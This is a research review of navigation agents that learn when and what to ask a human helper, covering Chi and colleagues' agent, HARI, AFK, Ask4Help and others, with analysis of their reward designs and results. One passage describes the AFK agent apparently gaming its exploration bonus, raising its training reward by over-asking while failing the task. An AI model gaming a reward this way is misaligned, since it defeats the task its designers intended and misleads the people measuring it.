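Chi and colleagues' agent loses some reward for every question and learns by trial and error when a question is worth that loss. It does not use labels like the ones a teacher adds after each episode to teach Nguyen and Daumé's agent when to ask.

The task is Room-to-Room, whose written directions average 29 words and are often ambiguous. One set tells the agent to stop just before the bed when it could enter either of two bedrooms, and others only say "walk a bit". One question can resolve ambiguities that better navigation can't. The agent always asks "What should I do next?" and gets a single move as the answer, so it has no further directions to misread.

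### Why staying on the route reduces questions

The agent learns to navigate partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning. The imitation labels name only moves, so the agent has to learn about asking from the reward. Because the main reward, plus 2 for success or minus 2 for failure, arrives only at the end, Chi and colleagues add two shaping terms, which reward or penalise each step along the way:

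distance term = (old distance to the target) − (new distance to the target)

deviation term = −(distance from the new position to the nearest point on the described route)

(The formula printed in the paper uses the route point nearest to the agent's old position, which would penalise correct steps too. The version here follows the paper's explanation of the term.)

Suppose the agent is on the route, 10 metres from the target. A step along the route to a point 8.5 metres from the target gains 1.5. A step to a point 8 metres from the target but 3 metres off the route gains 2 and loses 3, for a total of −1. Room-to-Room's routes are shortest paths, so the two terms mostly favour the same steps until the agent strays. After that, the distance term favours any step closer to the target, while the deviation term favours going back to the route.

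The deviation term stopped the agent from asking at every step, and the agent succeeded just as often with fewer questions. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the agent meeting fewer ambiguities on the described route. Instructions that mention a staircase and a sofa help only an agent that can see them. An agent that cuts through another room has no usable instructions, so it has a reason to ask at every junction.

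At low penalties, an agent could gain reward by asking at every step, so constant asking was not necessarily a failure to learn. A task takes about five moves and a stop, so at a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking every time subtracts about 0.6. With a helper that is always right, an agent that did this would almost always succeed and earn about 1.4 in total. The agent trained at that penalty with both shaping terms earned about 0.74 per task in unseen houses, not counting the shaping terms.

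The deviation term may also reduce the number of questions more directly. Chi and colleagues' formula applies the shaping terms at every step, and the agent stays where it is when it asks. An agent 3 metres off the route would therefore lose another 3 in reward by asking, far more than the nominal penalty of 0.1.

### The trained agent against a threshold

The simpler agent asks whenever the probabilities of its two most likely moves differ by less than the confidence threshold ε. The table gives questions per task and success rates for this agent and the trained one.

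| Agent | Questions, seen | Success, seen | Questions, unseen | Success, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 55.1% | 0 | 47.1% |
| Threshold, ε = 0.1 | 0.58 | 61.4% | 0.56 | 56.2% |
| Threshold, ε = 0.2 | 1.00 | 69.3% | 0.96 | 63.3% |
| Threshold, ε = 0.3 | 1.34 | 75.9% | 1.33 | 69.5% |
| Threshold, ε = 0.4 | 1.67 | 82.2% | 1.68 | 75.6% |
| Threshold, ε = 0.5 | 1.95 | 85.4% | 1.99 | 80.7% |
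| Trained, penalty 0.1 | 1.25 | 79.0% | 1.92 | 73.2% |
| Trained, penalty 0.2 | 0.84 | 69.0% | 1.59 | 71.0% |
| Trained, penalty 0.3 | 0.74 | 70.4% | 1.41 | 67.6% |
| Trained, penalty 0.4 | 0.38 | 63.2% | 0.85 | 59.8% |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 0.06 | 59.0% | 0.15 | 49.4% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the two agents perform about equally well when questions make up the same share of their actions. But the trained agent did better in seen houses, and the threshold agent did better in unseen ones. At 1.25 questions per task in seen houses, the trained agent succeeded 79.0% of the time, while interpolating between the threshold agent's results gives about 74%. At 1.92 questions per task in unseen houses, the trained agent succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with about 79% for the threshold agent. The study gives no margins of error and doesn't repeat the training, so small differences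 in the table mean little. But the pattern suggests that some of what the agent learned about when to ask applied only to the houses it trained in.

The trained agent asked more often in unfamiliar houses than in familiar ones, about 50% more at the lowest penalty. The threshold agent asked equally often in both, although without help its navigator failed more in unfamiliar houses. The navigator's probabilities evidently didn't become less decisive when its choices got worse.

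In unseen houses, each increase in ε raised success by 16 to 18 percentage points per extra question. If indecision were a good measure of how much help would benefit the agent, the questions asked at the smallest gaps should have helped the most. They may not have done so, or some routes may have had several difficult junctions, so that one answer helped little without the others.

At that rate, a question gained the agent at least the 12.5 points needed to offset even the highest penalty. Yet the agent trained with a penalty of 0.5 hardly asked. It may have learned the training routes so well that asking helped less there, or the penalty may have taught it not to ask before it learned how useful the answers were.

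Chi and colleagues claim in their abstract that success rises "by at least 15%" with one question on average, almost certainly meaning percentage points. With ε = 0.2, the threshold agent asked an average of 0.96 questions in unseen houses and gained 16.2 points, a relative gain of 34%. In seen houses, it gained 14.2 points with one question, slightly below the claimed minimum. The study didn't include an agent that asks at random, so it can't show how much of the gain came from good timing.

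An agent trained to ask for help can learn patterns that a single cutoff can't express. *CAVEN* (2023) describes an agent that navigates by sound and sight and can either request directions or ask a question of its own, with a penalty if the question is wrong. It requested directions when it had little confidence in where the sound came from, but asked its own questions more often when it was moderately confident and so had a plausible guess for the helper to confirm.

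### When the helper gives wrong answers

A person looking at a robot's camera image may direct the robot through the wrong door. Chi and colleagues simulate this by making the user err with probability C. When the user errs, the chance of each wrong move is proportional to e^(−angle), where the angle is measured from the correct move, so the wrong answer is usually close in direction to the right one. Suppose the correct door is straight ahead and two others are 30 and 90 degrees to the right. With C = 0.4 and angles in radians, the user names the correct door 60% of the time, the door at 30 degrees about 30% and the door at 90 degrees about 10%.

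The test compared the versions that asked most, in unseen houses.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Trained: questions | Trained: success | Threshold: questions | Threshold: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 73.2% | 1.99 | 80.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 73.1% | 1.99 | 74.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.69 | 73.1% | 1.99 | 68.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.55 | 73.2% | 1.99 | 61.9% |
| 0.4 | 4.44 | 72.2% | 1.94 | 56.2% |

The trained agent kept its success rate almost constant by asking more than twice as many questions. The threshold agent asked as often as before, and its success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points. When 10% of answers were wrong, the threshold agent was still the better choice because it succeeded slightly more often and asked fewer questions.

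Chi and colleagues say that the trained agent adapts to the noise. It probably did this by asking again once a wrong answer had led it off the route and it was lost, rather than by judging the helper's reliability. They describe the errors as occurring at test time, so the agent apparently had no chance to learn about them in training. With C = 0.4, its 4.44 questions brought about 2.7 correct answers, compared with 1.9 when every answer was correct. This fits the explanation, because the agent would need some of the extra correct answers to undo wrong turns. The threshold agent took wrong turns too, but they didn't make its top two moves any closer in probability.

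Asking more was worthwhile here because the penalty was only 0.1. The 2.5 extra questions added about 0.25 in penalties, equivalent to 6 points of success, much less than the threshold agent lost. With a higher penalty, an agent that weighed each question properly might ask an unreliable helper less, since each answer would help less. The people who gave the worst directions would also have to answer the most questions, nearly one for every move.

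### Asking again in similar situations

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the trained agent keeps asking in similar situations. HANNA's agent repeated requests within a task, but this one also repeats them across tasks. Because an answer changes what the agent does next but not its policy, a household could have to explain the same junction every day.

Chi and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the agent on its past interactions. The agent first performs 1,500 tasks in the 11 unseen houses, asking questions as it goes, and then trains on the paths it took with the help of the answers. It succeeded in 55.4% of the remaining 849 tasks in the same houses, where it was not allowed to ask. An agent prepared by an earlier method, in which the agent samples routes in the new building and a program describes them, succeeded in 50.4%. When some of the test routes had also appeared among the 1,500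 tasks, with different descriptions, the fine-tuned agent's success rate was 64.9%.

At 1.92 questions per task, the preparation would take about 2,900 questions, or 260 per house. The preparation recovers only part of the benefit of asking questions during a task, when the agent succeeded 73.2% of the time. Because retraining inside someone's home may have to be quick, Chi and colleagues also tried a version that uses only imitation. It reached 51.4%, compared with 48.3% for the earlier method prepared in the same way.

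The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning fixes the original fault. That would require letting the agent ask questions after fine-tuning and checking whether it asks less often in places where it has already received an answer.

### A learner that outgrows its guide

*Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (Kolb, Lang et al., 2019) also penalises requests, but its learner asks during training. The learner works in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "Go to the purple ball", and sees only a 7-by-7 patch in front of it. At each step, a small network called the gate outputs 1 to request guidance or 0 to act alone. After a request, the learner receives one of nine possible messages from a guide before it chooses its move. The guide has the same view as the learner, and its only advantage is that it has already been trained.

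The learner imitates an expert program, and the penalty is part of the loss:

loss = −log(probability of the expert's move) + λ × (1 if the learner asks, 0 if not)

Kolb and colleagues use λ = 0.3 in the easiest level. If a message would raise the probability of the right move from 0.6 to 0.9, it lowers the first term by 0.41, so asking reduces the loss. A rise from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the term by only 0.17, so asking increases the loss. In a harder level, where λ is 0.05, asking reduces the loss in both cases. Unlike Chi and colleagues' agent, the learner weighs the penalty against its accuracy on the current move rather than success in the whole task.

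On the easiest level, the gate started open, so the learner asked at every step for about ten epochs (rounds of training). It then asked less often, and from epoch 50 it acted alone about 80% of the time. Its success rate dipped between epochs 10 and 30, which did not happen to learners that always or never had guidance. Kolb and colleagues think it had to adjust to losing messages it had come to rely on. When they forced the gate shut early in training, the learner was hardly more accurate than before training, so almost everything it had learned by then depended on the guide.

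After epoch 30, the learner succeeded almost every time, but so did one trained without guidance, so the guide had only made early learning faster. Late in training, many runs were more accurate with the gate forced shut than with it forced open. By then the policy had trained mostly without messages, so an unrequested one could disrupt it. But the requests it still made came at steps where its loss was high and where a message lowered the loss more than it would have elsewhere.

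The learner soon stopped asking before it moved forward, the most common action, but kept asking before turns. In some runs it asked mainly before left turns and in others mainly before right turns. Kolb and colleagues suggest that either habit gets it help when it can't tell which way to turn. Within an episode, it asked more at the start than in the middle, and most at the end, near the object. They compare this to a hiker who checks the map before setting out and again close to the destination.

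Many of these findings held in the harder level, although the learner overfitted there, doing better on its training tasks than on new ones. Kolb and colleagues tested each learner only on new tasks from the level it had trained on, so the study doesn't show whether a learner's asking habits would transfer to another kind of task.

### Learning to ask without recorded conversations

In dialogue navigation, the agent starts with only the name of a target object and gets directions by asking. Earlier agents depended on recorded conversations between people and could ask only at preset locations. *Self-Motivated Communication Agent for Real-World Vision-Dialog Navigation* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCoA, an agent that needs no such recordings. One policy decides whether to ask, based on how uncertain the agent is about its next move. Another scores candidate questions and picks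 the one predicted to be most informative. The agent learns both policies and how to navigate through a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

According to *UNMuTe* (Rawal, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024), SCoA's questions come from templates with yes-or-no answers, and the agent earns a reward when the answer is yes. This makes sense when the agent has several options, because with four doors, a yes identifies the right one while a no leaves three. But the reward also favours questions to which the agent can already predict a yes. If the agent assigns yes a 95% probability, the answer provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely. The policy that decides whether to ask may limit this, since it is meant to call for a question only when the agent is uncertain.

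SCoA also learns to imitate the helper's answers, so it can answer its own questions when nobody is available. But the answers it generates can't include information about the house that only the helper has.

The usual measure in this task is goal progress, the number of metres by which the agent reduces its distance to the target. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) reports goal progress for SCoA of 19.5 metres in seen houses and 11.2 in unseen ones, where the shortest path would give 32.8 and 29.3. An older system that asked at regular intervals scored 14.0 and 5.6. The two systems differ in more than when they ask, so SCoA's higher scores don't show that choosing when to ask helped.

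Rawal and colleagues test timing more closely. Their agent asks when the entropy of its move probabilities exceeds a threshold, which they trained to match the moments when people asked in recorded conversations. In unseen houses, it made 13.35 metres of progress, compared with 13.13 for a version that asked every five steps. But the fixed-schedule version reached the target more often, in 9.6% of tasks against 7.3%. Human conversations may be a poor source of examples for learning when to ask. Chi and colleagues had argued that an agent's questions should follow from its own confusions, which may differ from people's.

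## Choosing what to ask for as well as when

People recognise furniture so easily that they rarely ask what is next to them, but a robot with poor vision may need to ask. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé therefore don't train their agent on questions that people have asked. Their framework, HARI (Human-Assisted Reinforced Interaction), gives the agent three kinds of request, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning which one helps in each situation. The agents in VNLA and *Just Ask* had only one kind of request, so they could choose only when to ask.

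HARI's agent can ask for:

- its location, which brings a fuller description of where it is;
- the goal, which brings a fuller description of where it has to go;
- a subgoal, which is an easier place to reach first.

### The task and the stack of goals

The agent has to find an object in a type of room, such as a mug in a kitchen, in the same collection of scanned houses that VNLA and HANNA use. The user has one spot in mind, and the agent succeeds only if it stops exactly there, even if the house has other mugs in other kitchens. The helper is a program with access to the agent's position, the target spot and the shortest path between them.

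The agent receives lists of features, such as the name of the room and the direction and distance of nearby objects, instead of camera images. The navigation policy first trains with full lists. Afterwards, the agent normally receives reduced lists, which omit the room's name and include only the 100 most common of about 1,000 kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues use the reduced lists to imitate a robot that trained in a good simulator and sees less well in a real house. When the agent asks about its location or the goal, it receives the full list for that place.

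When the agent asks for a subgoal, the helper describes a place about halfway along the shortest path, but no more than three viewpoints away. If that place is the next viewpoint, the helper gives the move instead.

The agent keeps its goals in a stack, a list in which only the top item is active. Suppose it is looking for a rice cooker:

1. It asks about the goal. The answer, "in the kitchen, next to a sink", replaces the original description.
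2. It gets stuck and asks for a subgoal. "Find the statue in the hallway" goes on top of the stack, and the navigation policy heads for the statue.
3. It declares the subgoal done, which removes it from the stack and makes the rice cooker the active goal again.
4. It declares the main goal done, and the task ends.

The asking policy therefore has five choices at every step: the three requests, letting the navigation policy make a move, and declaring the active goal done. In the main experiments the stack has room for two goals, so the agent must finish or abandon one subgoal before it can ask for another.

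### What a request costs

Every request and every move carries a penalty of 0.01. When the agent ends the task, it also receives a penalty of 1 for each step left on the shortest path to the goal. A request is therefore worth making if it brings the agent's final position closer to the goal by a hundredth of a step on average. The penalty hardly discourages asking, though each request also uses one of the 30 time steps in a task.

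The agent pays the largest cost only at the end, which makes it hard to work out which earlier choices were good. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adjust the cost of each action:

adjusted cost = cost + (distance to the active goal after the action) − (distance to the active goal before it).

Suppose the main goal is 6 steps away and the agent asks for a subgoal 3 steps away. Because the active goal is now closer, the request has an adjusted cost of 0.01 + 3 − 6 = −2.99, which looks like a large gain. Each of the three moves to the subgoal has an adjusted cost of −0.99. When the agent declares the subgoal done, the main goal becomes active again at a distance of 3, which adds 3 and cancels the gain from switching to a closer goal. The total is −2.96, which is the cost of four actions at 0.01 each minus the 3 steps of progress toward the main goal. Over a whole task, all the added distances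 cancel except the starting distance, which the agent can't influence, so the adjustment speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

The training method, advantage actor-critic, uses an actor network to make the choices and a critic network to predict the total remaining cost. If the critic predicts 4 and the actual cost is only 1, training makes the actor's choice more likely in similar situations. The actor's inputs are the navigation policy's internal state and move probabilities, and the actor's own previous choice.

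HARI's navigation policy first trains in 36 houses, then stays fixed while the asking policy trains in houses the navigation policy has seen and 18 it hasn't. This probably avoids the shortage of "ask" examples in VNLA and HANNA, because the navigation policy can't improve during this stage and often gets lost in the 18 new houses. The experiments don't include an asking policy trained only in the original 36 houses, so they don't show how much the extra houses helped.

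### The sevenfold gain

The tests use three kinds of task: a new starting room in a seen house, a new kind of object in a seen house, and an unseen house. The table gives success rates, with requests per task averaged over all three.

| What the agent asks for | Requests | Seen, new start | Seen, new object | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| The goal, once | 1.0 | 67.2% | 56.6% | 9.7% |
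| Its location, before every move | 12.0 | 77.9% | 30.6% | 4.1% |
| Both of these | 12.0 | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| All three types, at random | 4.7 | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| All three types, learned | 4.8 | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned, but the helper picks the type at random | 6.9 | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |
| Learned, and the agent always reaches its subgoals | 6.3 | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

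Nguyen and colleagues claim that asking for help improves success by up to seven times over acting alone. This holds only in unseen houses, where the success rate rises from 3.0% to 19.8%, or 6.6 times. The gain is nearly fivefold for new objects and twofold for new starting rooms. In percentage points, however, the gain is smallest in unseen houses, at 17, compared with 62 for new objects and 42 for new starting rooms. The sevenfold gain is large mainly because the agent almost never succeeded alone.

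The single-type rows show why a choice of requests is useful. In a seen house with a familiar kind of object, knowing its own location helped the agent more than a better description of the goal, probably because the navigation policy had memorised the house and lacked only the agent's position in it. With a new kind of object, the goal description helped far more. In an unseen house, a location request added only about one percentage point, since "you are in the living room, next to a couch" doesn't include a route to the kitchen.

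In unseen houses, the learned policy also beat the agent that asked for the goal once and for its location before every move. In seen houses that agent did better, but it made more than twice as many requests. It never asked for subgoals, which may explain most of the learned policy's lead in unseen houses.

A fairer comparison is with the agent that makes all three types of request at random. It asks about the goal first, as the learned policy does, and makes almost the same average number of each request. The learned policy beat it by 7 points for new starting rooms and unseen houses, and by 10 for new objects. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to making requests at better points in a task. But the learned policy also asked for about 3.5 times as many subgoals in unseen houses as for new objects. If the random agent had the same request allowance in every setting, as its description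 suggests, part of the 7-point lead in unseen houses comes from the learned policy asking more there.

Choosing the right type of request contributed less than being able to ask at all. An agent trained with a helper that ignored the requested type and answered with a random one still reached a 16.1% success rate in unseen houses, though it needed 6.9 requests per task. That was only 3.7 points below the learned policy with a cooperative helper, which gained 16.8 points over acting alone.

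Most failures in unseen houses came from not reaching the subgoals. With a navigation policy that always reached them, a newly trained asking policy succeeded in 92.6% of tasks and requested only subgoals. HARI's real navigation policy evidently struggled to reach places only three viewpoints away in unseen houses. The agent's main difficulty, as in HANNA, was using the help it got.

### How the mix of requests changes

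The agent made an average of 4.8 requests per task, and requests made up about a quarter of all its actions. Of these requests, 44% were for the location, 35% for a subgoal and 21% for the goal. The agent usually asked about the goal only once, in the first step, because a second answer would add nothing. Location requests gradually became less frequent as the task went on. Most subgoal requests came in the middle, after the agent had tried to reach the main goal and failed.

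The agent asked for its location and for subgoals more often as the tasks became less familiar. On the tasks used for development, it requested about 1 subgoal per task for new objects and about 3.5 in unseen houses. The asking policy's inputs didn't label which houses were unfamiliar, so it must have inferred this from the navigation policy's state and probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the penalty for each action. At 0.5 per action, the agent ended every task immediately and always failed. An average task took about 16 moves and requests, which would add up to a penalty of 8, and the routes were only 5 to 10 viewpoints long, so giving up at the start was penalized about as much as trying. As the penalty per action fell, the agent asked for more subgoals and moved more, while its other requests stayed about the same. The experiment changed the penalties for moving and asking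 together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for asking.

A larger stack lets the agent ask for a subgoal of a subgoal, which brings the next target even closer. These results also come from the development tasks.

| Goals the stack can hold | Subgoal requests | Location requests | Seen, new start | Seen, new object | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 92.2% | 78.4% | 12.5% |
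| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 83.2% | 78.6% | 33.5% |

In unseen houses, each extra level raised success by 9 to 12 points. For new starting rooms in seen houses, it lowered success because the agent replaced location requests, which were more useful there, with subgoal requests. For new objects, the agent with the largest stack asked for 4.5 subgoals per task instead of 1.0 and gained almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the critic overestimating the value of asking for subgoals. The penalty was 0.01 per request, so the 3.5 extra requests added only 0.035, which did little to correct the mistake.

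### When the agent has to compose the question

HARI's agent picks one of three requests. In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) have the agent build its query from words. They created Q-BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, and Q-TextWorld, a set of text-game tasks about finding and preparing ingredients. A query consists of a question word, an adjective and a noun, as in "where's Mary's toy". The vocabulary allows 2 × 22 × 24 = 1,056 queries in the grid world and 7 × 38 × 45 = 11,970 in the text game. The helper answers from a store of facts, many of them irrelevant to the task, and replies "I don't know" when it has no answer.

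In one grid-world task, the agent has to find Mary's toy, which is in one of two suitcases, and opening either one ends the episode. The agent needs to learn what Mary's toy is and then which suitcase holds it. If it asks only the first question and learns that the toy is a ball, it still doesn't know where the ball is, so it succeeds half the time. Asking only where the ball is doesn't help either, because the agent wouldn't know that the ball was Mary's. The reward improves only if the agent asks both questions and uses the answers correctly. If it chose queries at random, it would make a particular pair of queries in order about once in 1.1 million tries.

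Until that happens, queries only take up time, so an ordinary reinforcement learner has no reason to keep making them. Liu and colleagues gave one agent the ability to query but no further aid. It ended up never asking and found Mary's toy 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Schulze and Evans's planner BAMCP rarely queried for a similar reason.

Liu and colleagues' own agent, AFK (short for "Asking for Knowledge"), has three aids:

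- A notebook groups answers that are similar in wording, and the agent reads only the group that contains its instruction. "Mary's toy is the ball" joins the group because it resembles "find Mary's toy", and "the ball is in the red suitcase" joins through the first answer.
- The agent can use only adjectives and nouns from this group in its queries. If the group contains three of each, 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 queries remain instead of 1,056.
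- An exploration bonus adds 0.1 to the reward whenever an answer adds something new to the group.

With the bonus, the agent earns a reward immediately for each of the two questions about Mary's toy, before it has learned to open the right suitcase. It earns nothing for repeating a question or for getting an answer unrelated to the task.

AFK found Mary's toy in every test episode, but removing any one of the three aids brought its success rate back down to about 50%. In tasks that an agent could also solve by searching, queries mainly saved time. To find someone's favourite toy in a house of nine rooms, AFK took 17 steps on average, compared with 30 for an agent that couldn't ask. AFK succeeded more than 90% of the time on five of the six tasks that combined two basic ones, but never on the sixth. When Liu and colleagues combined three or four basic tasks, its success rate never exceeded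 5%.

The bonus is meant to make the agent ask at all, but it can also make it ask too much, a risk that HARI's cost adjustment avoids. HARI's added terms cancel out over a task, whereas AFK keeps every bonus it earns, so asking can raise its total reward even when the answers don't help. Finishing a text game earns 1, and a game lasts up to 20 steps. If the bonus there is also 0.1, ten new answers earn as much as finishing. In the hardest game, which required finding two ingredients and cutting each in the right way, AFK never succeeded, yet its training reward, which included the bonus, went up. Liu and colleagues suspect that it exploited the bonus by asking more questions than it needed.

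Names, colours and positions changed in every episode, so AFK couldn't memorise where things were. Liu and colleagues trained it on some pairs of basic tasks, then tested it on new pairings of the same tasks. It succeeded in 22.1% of episodes on one new pair and 35.6% on another, compared with 90.3% and 100% when it trained on those pairs directly. The agent with no aids managed 0.0% and 0.2% even after direct training. AFK usually made four queries on a pair it had trained on, which Liu and colleagues give as the ideal number, and more on an unseen pair.

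### How navigation agents ask now

With large pretrained models, agents no longer need to learn a query language from scratch. *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a multimodal model a tool for contacting a person, alongside tools for moving, looking and remembering. The model decides when to ask and writes its own question, which may be about an ambiguous instruction, the way ahead or an obstacle that it needs someone to move. It stores each answer with the place it concerns, for use on later visits. The agent averaged 1.87 interactions per episode and succeeded in all 400 episodes across four test sets. This success depended on the helper as well as the agent, so it doesn't by itself show how good the questions were.

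In *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should score questions separately from navigation, because a robot can ask a good question and still get lost, and because simulated answers can differ from run to run. In their test, the model does not navigate. It reads a description of a target and sees a series of images, first of lookalikes and finally of the target. For each image it can ask questions or decide whether the object matches, and one wrong decision ends the episode. Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model, completed 89% of episodes without a mistake and asked about one question per image. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on examples of questions and reasoning, completed 33% and asked 0.2 questions per image. Without this training, the same model completed 0.3% and asked 2.7 questions per image. When the description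 was only a category such as "bed", the fine-tuned model completed 3% of episodes, because it tended to decide at once when it most needed to ask. In full navigation with new kinds of object, it reached the target 9.6% of the time.

Navigation without help has improved much more. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's general-purpose model a single camera view and basic movement commands, with no navigation training, map or helper. The model succeeded in 81.3% of 100 tasks from a version of Room-to-Room in which the agent moves freely instead of jumping between viewpoints. On the original version, Chi and colleagues' agent succeeded in 47.1% of tasks in unseen houses without asking, and needed two questions per task to reach 80.7%. HARI's 19.8% is less comparable, because its agent had no route directions and had to stop at the exact spot.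 GPT-6 Astra still failed 8% of the tasks in all six runs and succeeded in only some of the runs on another 30%. In some failures it reported that it had arrived when it was in the wrong place. An ask action can prevent this mistake only if the agent is uncertain that it has arrived.

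## Ask4Help: calling an expert who takes the controls

Like HARI, Singh and colleagues' Ask4Help trains an asking policy on top of a fixed navigation policy. In Ask4Help, however, the expert takes over and keeps control until the asking policy chooses the agent again. The agent therefore doesn't have to use the help itself, and difficulty doing so caused most of the failures in unseen houses in HANNA and HARI. On the system's code page, Singh and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent is looking for a laptop but struggles to get past a chair. The asking policy calls the expert, who steers the agent around the chair, and the episode ends in success.

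### A small policy on a frozen agent

The underlying agent is EmbCLIP, which at the time had the best published results on both of the study's tasks. In object navigation, the agent must find an object such as an apple in a simulated home, and it succeeds if it ends the episode with such an object in view and within 1 metre. In room rearrangement, it sees one image of the room as it is and another of the room as it should be, and must put the objects back.

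EmbCLIP's recurrent network summarises what the agent has seen and done in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The asking policy receives only this hidden state from the agent, not the camera image or the move probabilities. The policy also has its own memory, so it could in principle track how long a search has lasted.

Ask4Help trains only the asking policy and keeps the agent frozen. Singh and colleagues point out that Chi and colleagues' ask action requires retraining the whole agent and adding reward terms to prevent constant asking. Freezing the agent also prevents the availability of help from changing how it moves. However, the frozen agent learns nothing from the expert, so the policy may call for help repeatedly from the same spot.

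Singh and colleagues trained EmbCLIP on 75% of the training scenes (45 for navigation, 60 for rearrangement) and the asking policy on the other 25%. They chose this split to simulate having a finished agent and a little new data. As in HARI, using separate scenes probably also gives the policy more examples of when to ask. The policy needed few scenes; training it on only six lowered navigation success by about 2 percentage points at the same level of help.

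Singh and colleagues tested the asking policy in scenes where neither it nor the agent had trained. The policy worked in these new rooms, but they don't give results for the training scenes, so their study doesn't show how much worse it did in new rooms than in familiar ones.

The hidden state may not be the best input for an asking policy. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) also add an asking policy to an already trained agent. Their main methods train without an expert, but for comparison they trained some policies by reinforcement learning with the expert present. In 15 of 19 environments, these policies did better when their input included the raw observations than when it was limited to the agent's hidden state or move probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop a clear internal signal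 of its uncertainty.

### What the penalties favour

In navigation, the penalties are 10 for failure, 1 for the first call and 0.01 per expert step. A call that leads to 20 expert steps therefore adds a penalty of 1.2, so it is worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points. After the first call, another 20 expert steps add only 0.2, equivalent to 2 percentage points of success, so the policy has little incentive to give control back to the agent before the task is finished.

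The reward doesn't penalize the agent's own steps, so the policy can let the agent search for as long as it has a fair chance of succeeding alone, and call the expert only when that chance is gone. This is roughly what Singh and colleagues want, since they say a good policy should call only after an exhaustive search. But it makes the user wait. Episodes averaged 169.5 steps with help and 168 without, although the expert could have finished most of them much sooner.

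The failure penalty did not work for rearrangement. EmbCLIP fails about 93% of the time on this task, so another failure gives an asking policy little information. Singh and colleagues replaced the failure penalty with the task's existing reward, and set the penalties for asking at 0.5 for the first call and 0.02 for each step the expert takes.

### One policy for different users

Users differ in how much interruption they will accept to keep a robot from failing. Singh and colleagues train one policy for all of them, rather than a separate policy for each kind of user. At the start of each training episode, they pick a failure penalty from 1 to 30 at random and keep it for the whole episode. They encode it as 12 learned numbers, which the policy receives along with the agent's hidden state. The policy can therefore learn when to ask for help at each penalty, and a user can change the penalty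 later without retraining.

A call that leads to 20 expert steps justifies its penalties if it raises the chance of success by at least 1.2 divided by the failure penalty. That is 4 percentage points at a failure penalty of 30 and 60 points at a failure penalty of 2.

In the tests, letting the expert take 4% of the steps raised success by 16 points over the agent alone. When the expert took 17%, success exceeded 92%.

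The setting represents how much the user minds failure, not how often the robot will ask, so a user who wants at most one call a day has to find the right value by trial and error. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) instead has the designer choose the number of interventions allowed across the test tasks, then look for the penalty per request that keeps the agent within that number. Ask4Help also fixes the ratio between the penalties for the first call and for later steps, so a user who doesn't mind being called but hates long takeovers can't indicate this.

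### Success and help side by side

Singh and colleagues report in their abstract that success rose from 52% to 86% with 13% help in navigation, and from 7% to 90.4% with 39% help in rearrangement. The detailed results agree, except that the figure for help in navigation is slightly lower, at 11% to 12%.

In the table, "random" means the expert takes each step with a fixed probability. "Threshold" means Chi and colleagues' confidence threshold, with cutoff ε.

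| Task | When the expert acts | Expert's share of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Never | 0% | 52.4% |
| Navigation | Learned policy | 12% | 86.3% |
| Navigation | Learned policy, set to ask more | 17% | over 92% |
| Navigation | Random | 41% | over 90% |
| Rearrangement | Never | 0% | 6.9% |
| Rearrangement | Learned policy | 39% | 90.4% |
| Rearrangement | Random | 40% | 77.5% |
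| Rearrangement | Random | 50% | 83.6% |
| Rearrangement | Random | 70% | 89.6% |
| Rearrangement | Threshold, ε = 0.2 | 48% | 81.4% |
| Rearrangement | Threshold, ε = 0.3 | 63% | 89.9% |
| Rearrangement | Always | 100% | 92.8% |

In navigation, the learned policy beat both random and threshold asking at every level of help tested. The simpler rules had a slight advantage in this comparison because they used a version of EmbCLIP trained on all the training scenes.

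Threshold asking did little better than random asking in rearrangement. When the expert took 48% of the steps, threshold asking succeeded 81.4% of the time, compared with about 82% for random asking, interpolated from its results. At 63%, threshold asking was ahead by less than 2 points. The same rule had done well in Chi and colleagues' experiments, where the agent succeeded about half the time without help. An agent that nearly always fails is probably often confident in a wrong action, and a confidence threshold won't trigger a request for help in those cases.

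### How much of the success belongs to the agent

The success rates in the table measure the agent and the expert together. In rearrangement, the pair came within 2.4 points of the expert working alone, but the agent succeeded 6.9% of the time without help, so the joint rate is weak evidence of the agent's own ability.

The comparison with random asking is more informative. The learned policy led by 13 points with almost the same amount of help, but the comparison tests how long the expert keeps control as well as when it is called. If the expert takes each step with a probability of 40%, it keeps control for an average of only 1.7 steps before the agent acts again and may undo its work. The learned policy can leave the expert in charge for as long as necessary. A better test of timing would call the expert at a random moment and let it stay as long as it does under the learned policy.

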